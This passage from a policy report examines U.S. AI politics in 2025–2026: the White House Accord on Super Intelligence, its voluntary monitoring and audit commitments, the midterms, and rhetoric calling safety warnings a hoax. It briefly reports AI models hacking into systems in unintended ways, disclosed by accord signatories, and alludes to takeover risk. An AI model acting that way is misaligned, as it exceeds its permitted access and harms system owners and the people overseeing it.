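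Trump also tried to stop states from filling the gap. After the Senate removed the ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, he issued a December 2025 order threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke on "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk contrasts with Bletchley's focus on safety.

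Trump's return explains much of this change, but the decline began before it. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 four months before Trump took office, and France had already left "safety" out of the title of its February 2025 summit in Paris. By then, nothing like the disaster the letters warned of had happened, and investment in AI and competition with China were in the news every week, so officials turned to other matters.

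### Washington after Coxon's post

Coxon's post of 8 September 2026 drew political attention almost at once. By the next afternoon, Axios reported, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", a way to shut down dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, hoped such warnings would persuade his colleagues to regulate quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and one of the loudest advocates of beating China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

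Most of these politicians already agreed with Coxon. Sanders had proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, and Lieu was reviving an existing plan. Beyer had endorsed a statement on the dangers of superintelligence a year earlier, according to *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The post let them repeat their views to a larger audience. Cruz's remark is better evidence of a change of mind, though "guardrails" can mean anything from a pledge to a licence.

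President Trump publicly dismissed the warnings, blaming them on "negative forces" on 13 September and calling AI takeover a hoax in posts the next day. That same day, however, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Trump might soon meet AI executives to discuss safety and the government's role in it, according to Financial Express.

On 29 September, 15 days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use that phrase instead. Both Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang signed, after a month of disagreeing in public about whether the danger was real. The companies made four commitments:

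1. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but those auditors work to shared standards, and courts can punish them for fraud. The AI companies have promised to develop shared standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text also says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

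On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The companies' promises had no deadlines until 3 December, when they and the task force agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no penalty for missing any of these deadlines.

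Trump's remarks softened less than the accord might suggest. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two statements are consistent if guardrails are measures that companies adopt voluntarily.

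### What was law by December

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models. The administration's own legislative framework, which would override state AI laws, was still only a proposal, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The main American steps compare as follows:

| Step | Date | Force | Other likely causes |
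|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, later copied in New York and Illinois | September 2025 onwards | State law | The failure of SB 1047 |
| Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share early models for government testing | May 2026 | Voluntary | Came before the July hack and the September warnings |
| Trump's executive order on early access to models | 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | Came before the July hack and the September warnings |
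| Texas freezes new grid connections for data centres | August 2026 | Binding | Requests for power at more than five times the grid's record peak |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | The July hack, the coming election, the companies' own wishes |
| Local votes against data centres | 3 November 2026 | Mostly binding | Electricity bills and opposition to particular projects |
| Deadlines for auditors | 3 December 2026 | Voluntary | Carries out the accord |

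Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making such promises, and to check that the promises match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that advertised an outside audit but never had one done could face a consumer-protection case for misleading its customers, even though the accord carries no penalty.

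### What else could have caused these steps

Federal work on testing began before the September warnings. The May agreements made a Commerce Department centre, the renamed safety institute, responsible for testing, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The June order led to a confidential voluntary framework that gives the government priority access to advanced models. In the ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated the day after Coxon's post, campaigners asked Trump to publish that framework, which already existed.

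The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 is the obvious alternative explanation for the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the promise about unintended hacking to incidents that three signatories had disclosed. But OpenAI disclosed the hack in July, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for government help that same month, yet no accord followed for two months. The accord came three weeks after Coxon's post and 17 days after Amodei's essay, so the warnings probably explain its timing better than the hack does, while the hack explains more of its content.

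Amodei's essay also influenced the content of the commitments. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he had proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and the signatories promised outside auditors or evaluators. The government and the companies took up the least demanding part of his proposals, and none of the four commitments requires companies to slow down, which was his main request.

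Politics could have produced a similar text even if Coxon had said nothing. The signing took place five weeks before the midterm elections, when the president's support for AI was unpopular, and a voluntary accord let him show he was acting without passing a law. The companies also had reason to like it, since a promise they wrote themselves is easier to live with than a statute. Sam Altman had met Trump at a Republican convention in Dallas shortly before the hoax posts, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, though the report's source stressed that Altman regularly talks to both parties. Only the people in those meetings could say how much each of these causes mattered.

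The causes of the data-centre rules are clearer. *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (GZERO Media, 2026) reports that American electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025 and that data centres accounted for about 40% of the growth in demand. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that Democrats were already winning elections in November 2025 by demanding that data centres pay for their own energy. In March 2026, six months before Coxon resigned, AI companies signed a White House pledge that data centres would not raise household bills.

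In November, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, points out in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from zoning rules to outright bans. These measures were the most enforceable results of the autumn, and they had the least to do with warnings about extinction. People who want to stop superintelligence may welcome a ban on data centres, but most of those who voted for one had more immediate reasons.

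### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed AI safeguards in the midterms. The evidence supports a weaker claim. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an analysis published in Transformer four days before the election, found that AI fed into worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills, which helped Democrats. But it also reported that fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics on which Democrats spent advertising money.

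WilmerHale calls AI a "newly prominent issue" on which candidates of both parties campaigned. This is consistent with Transformer's finding, because candidates can talk about a subject that decides few votes. WilmerHale lists job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots as the main concerns. Extinction was an unusual campaign theme, although one advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause it.

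The election result changed who controls committees, subpoenas and the timetable for legislation. The day after the vote, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures, but that the result would determine what happens to AI. He expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. It would go further than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte.

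Hashim's forecast is bold. WilmerHale counted 55 Democratic senators and 256 Democratic representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so at least five Republicans would have to join the Democrats. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of each house, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would then need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives.

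Hashim thinks Trump may sign, because he hates losing and because AI companies are toning down their opposition. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) is more cautious and predicts that many proposals will fail before the 2028 election. It notes that Democrats disagree among themselves about whether to license AI companies, tax them or make them liable for harm.

Hearings are much more certain than laws, because a majority can hold them without the president. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a running list of the inquiries lawmakers promise in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Many entries concern other matters, such as Google's dealings with schools, chip exports to China and surveillance. WilmerHale also predicts hearings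 and subpoenas, but it advises companies under investigation and so has a commercial reason to expect many.

If a federal safety law passes in 2027, the warnings will deserve only part of the credit. Voters cared more about prices and the war with Iran than about AI, so the majority that passes the law will have been elected mostly on other issues. The warnings may have influenced what that majority does with its power. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be one of its members, and he had a finished law to copy before September. WilmerHale adds that a major cyberattack using AI could speed up legislation, which fits what happened in July.

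### How "fearmongering" works as a political argument

A politician who wants to reject a warning can dispute the evidence, argue that the remedy would do too much harm, or attack the motives of the people giving the warning. Johnson argued that the remedy would do too much harm when he said that emergency legislation would make the United States lose the race to China. An opponent can answer him with facts about how far ahead American companies are, or propose a joint slowdown. Calling a warning "fearmongering" is usually an attack on motives, and it moves the debate from whether AI is dangerous to why someone says it is.

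Trump made that move repeatedly. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that he called the warnings a "SICK conspiracy" and compared them with the investigation into Russian interference and his two impeachments. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, described him as recasting the safety debate in personal terms. The comparison lets supporters dismiss the warnings without learning about AI. Anyone who believed that the earlier accusations came from Trump's enemies can assume the same of this one, and a Republican who repeats the warning risks seeming to side with those enemies.

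Accusations about motives can also contradict one another. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President JD Vance said he felt a "bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", and said they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If the rules would ruin the companies, asking for them goes against the companies' interests and is therefore a sign of sincerity. The companies have a selfish reason to ask if the rules would protect them from lawsuits, but then Trump is wrong about the bankruptcy.

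Some of these replies did address the substance. Sacks admitted he could not see what the companies saw in their laboratories, and said he would support any company that slowed down on its own. Trump said the government already had criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The government had in fact temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models.

People who accept the warnings also attack motives. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said that Silicon Valley investors had an "implicit deal" with Trump, trading political support for a free hand on AI, according to Common Dreams. The New Republic pointed out that Trump had spent millions of dollars on shares in companies pursuing AI, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Neither these claims nor Anthropic's planned share sale shows how dangerous AI is.

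The hoax argument had a limited effect on what the government did. It may have helped keep the September measures voluntary, but this is hard to establish because Johnson and the White House opposed binding rules before Trump used the word "hoax". It did not prevent the accord, in which Trump endorsed controls against the kind of behaviour he had just called imaginary.

### Have rival campaigns polarised the issue?

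Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks that funding for opposing camps has polarised the field. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, she says that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or resist it, which weakens their response to AI's effects on civil rights.

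Republicans and Democrats still cooperate on AI, so the division between them seems far from complete. In 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously against the ban on state AI laws, and in September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress not to override those laws. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have a joint bill on AI liability. Also in September 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, headlined an assembly on AI in Washington. Both endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

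These alliances are broad partly because their members agree on little beyond keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Such an alliance can block a law it dislikes, as the Senate vote showed, more easily than it can agree on the wording of a new one.

Voters are also less divided than their leaders. In a poll that GZERO Media cited in March 2026, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The parties have begun to diverge on extinction, as YouGov's figures showed, but Trump's public stance is a more likely cause than the campaign groups Hickok has in mind.

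Campaign money may have divided Democrats from one another more than from Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, and Public First, the network that favours safeguards, fought mainly in primaries, and that both largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election. Alex Bores, who sponsored a safety bill in New York, lost a Democratic primary in which the industry spent money against him, while Wiener won his seat in California.

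Individual donors did favour one party. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. But Musk has warned about AI since 2014, so a donor's party does not reliably indicate how dangerous they think AI is.

AI may become a more partisan issue now that Democrats see an advantage in it. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of the Democratic group Tomorrow Together, said that voters had not known which party to trust on AI at the start of the campaign and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead (Riccardi, in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). Some Republicans, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, have distanced themselves from Trump's position, which would make a simple party split harder to sustain. A recorded vote on a safety bill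 in 2027 would be better evidence than either side's claims, because Republicans would have to choose between Trump and the limits on AI that most of their voters say they want.
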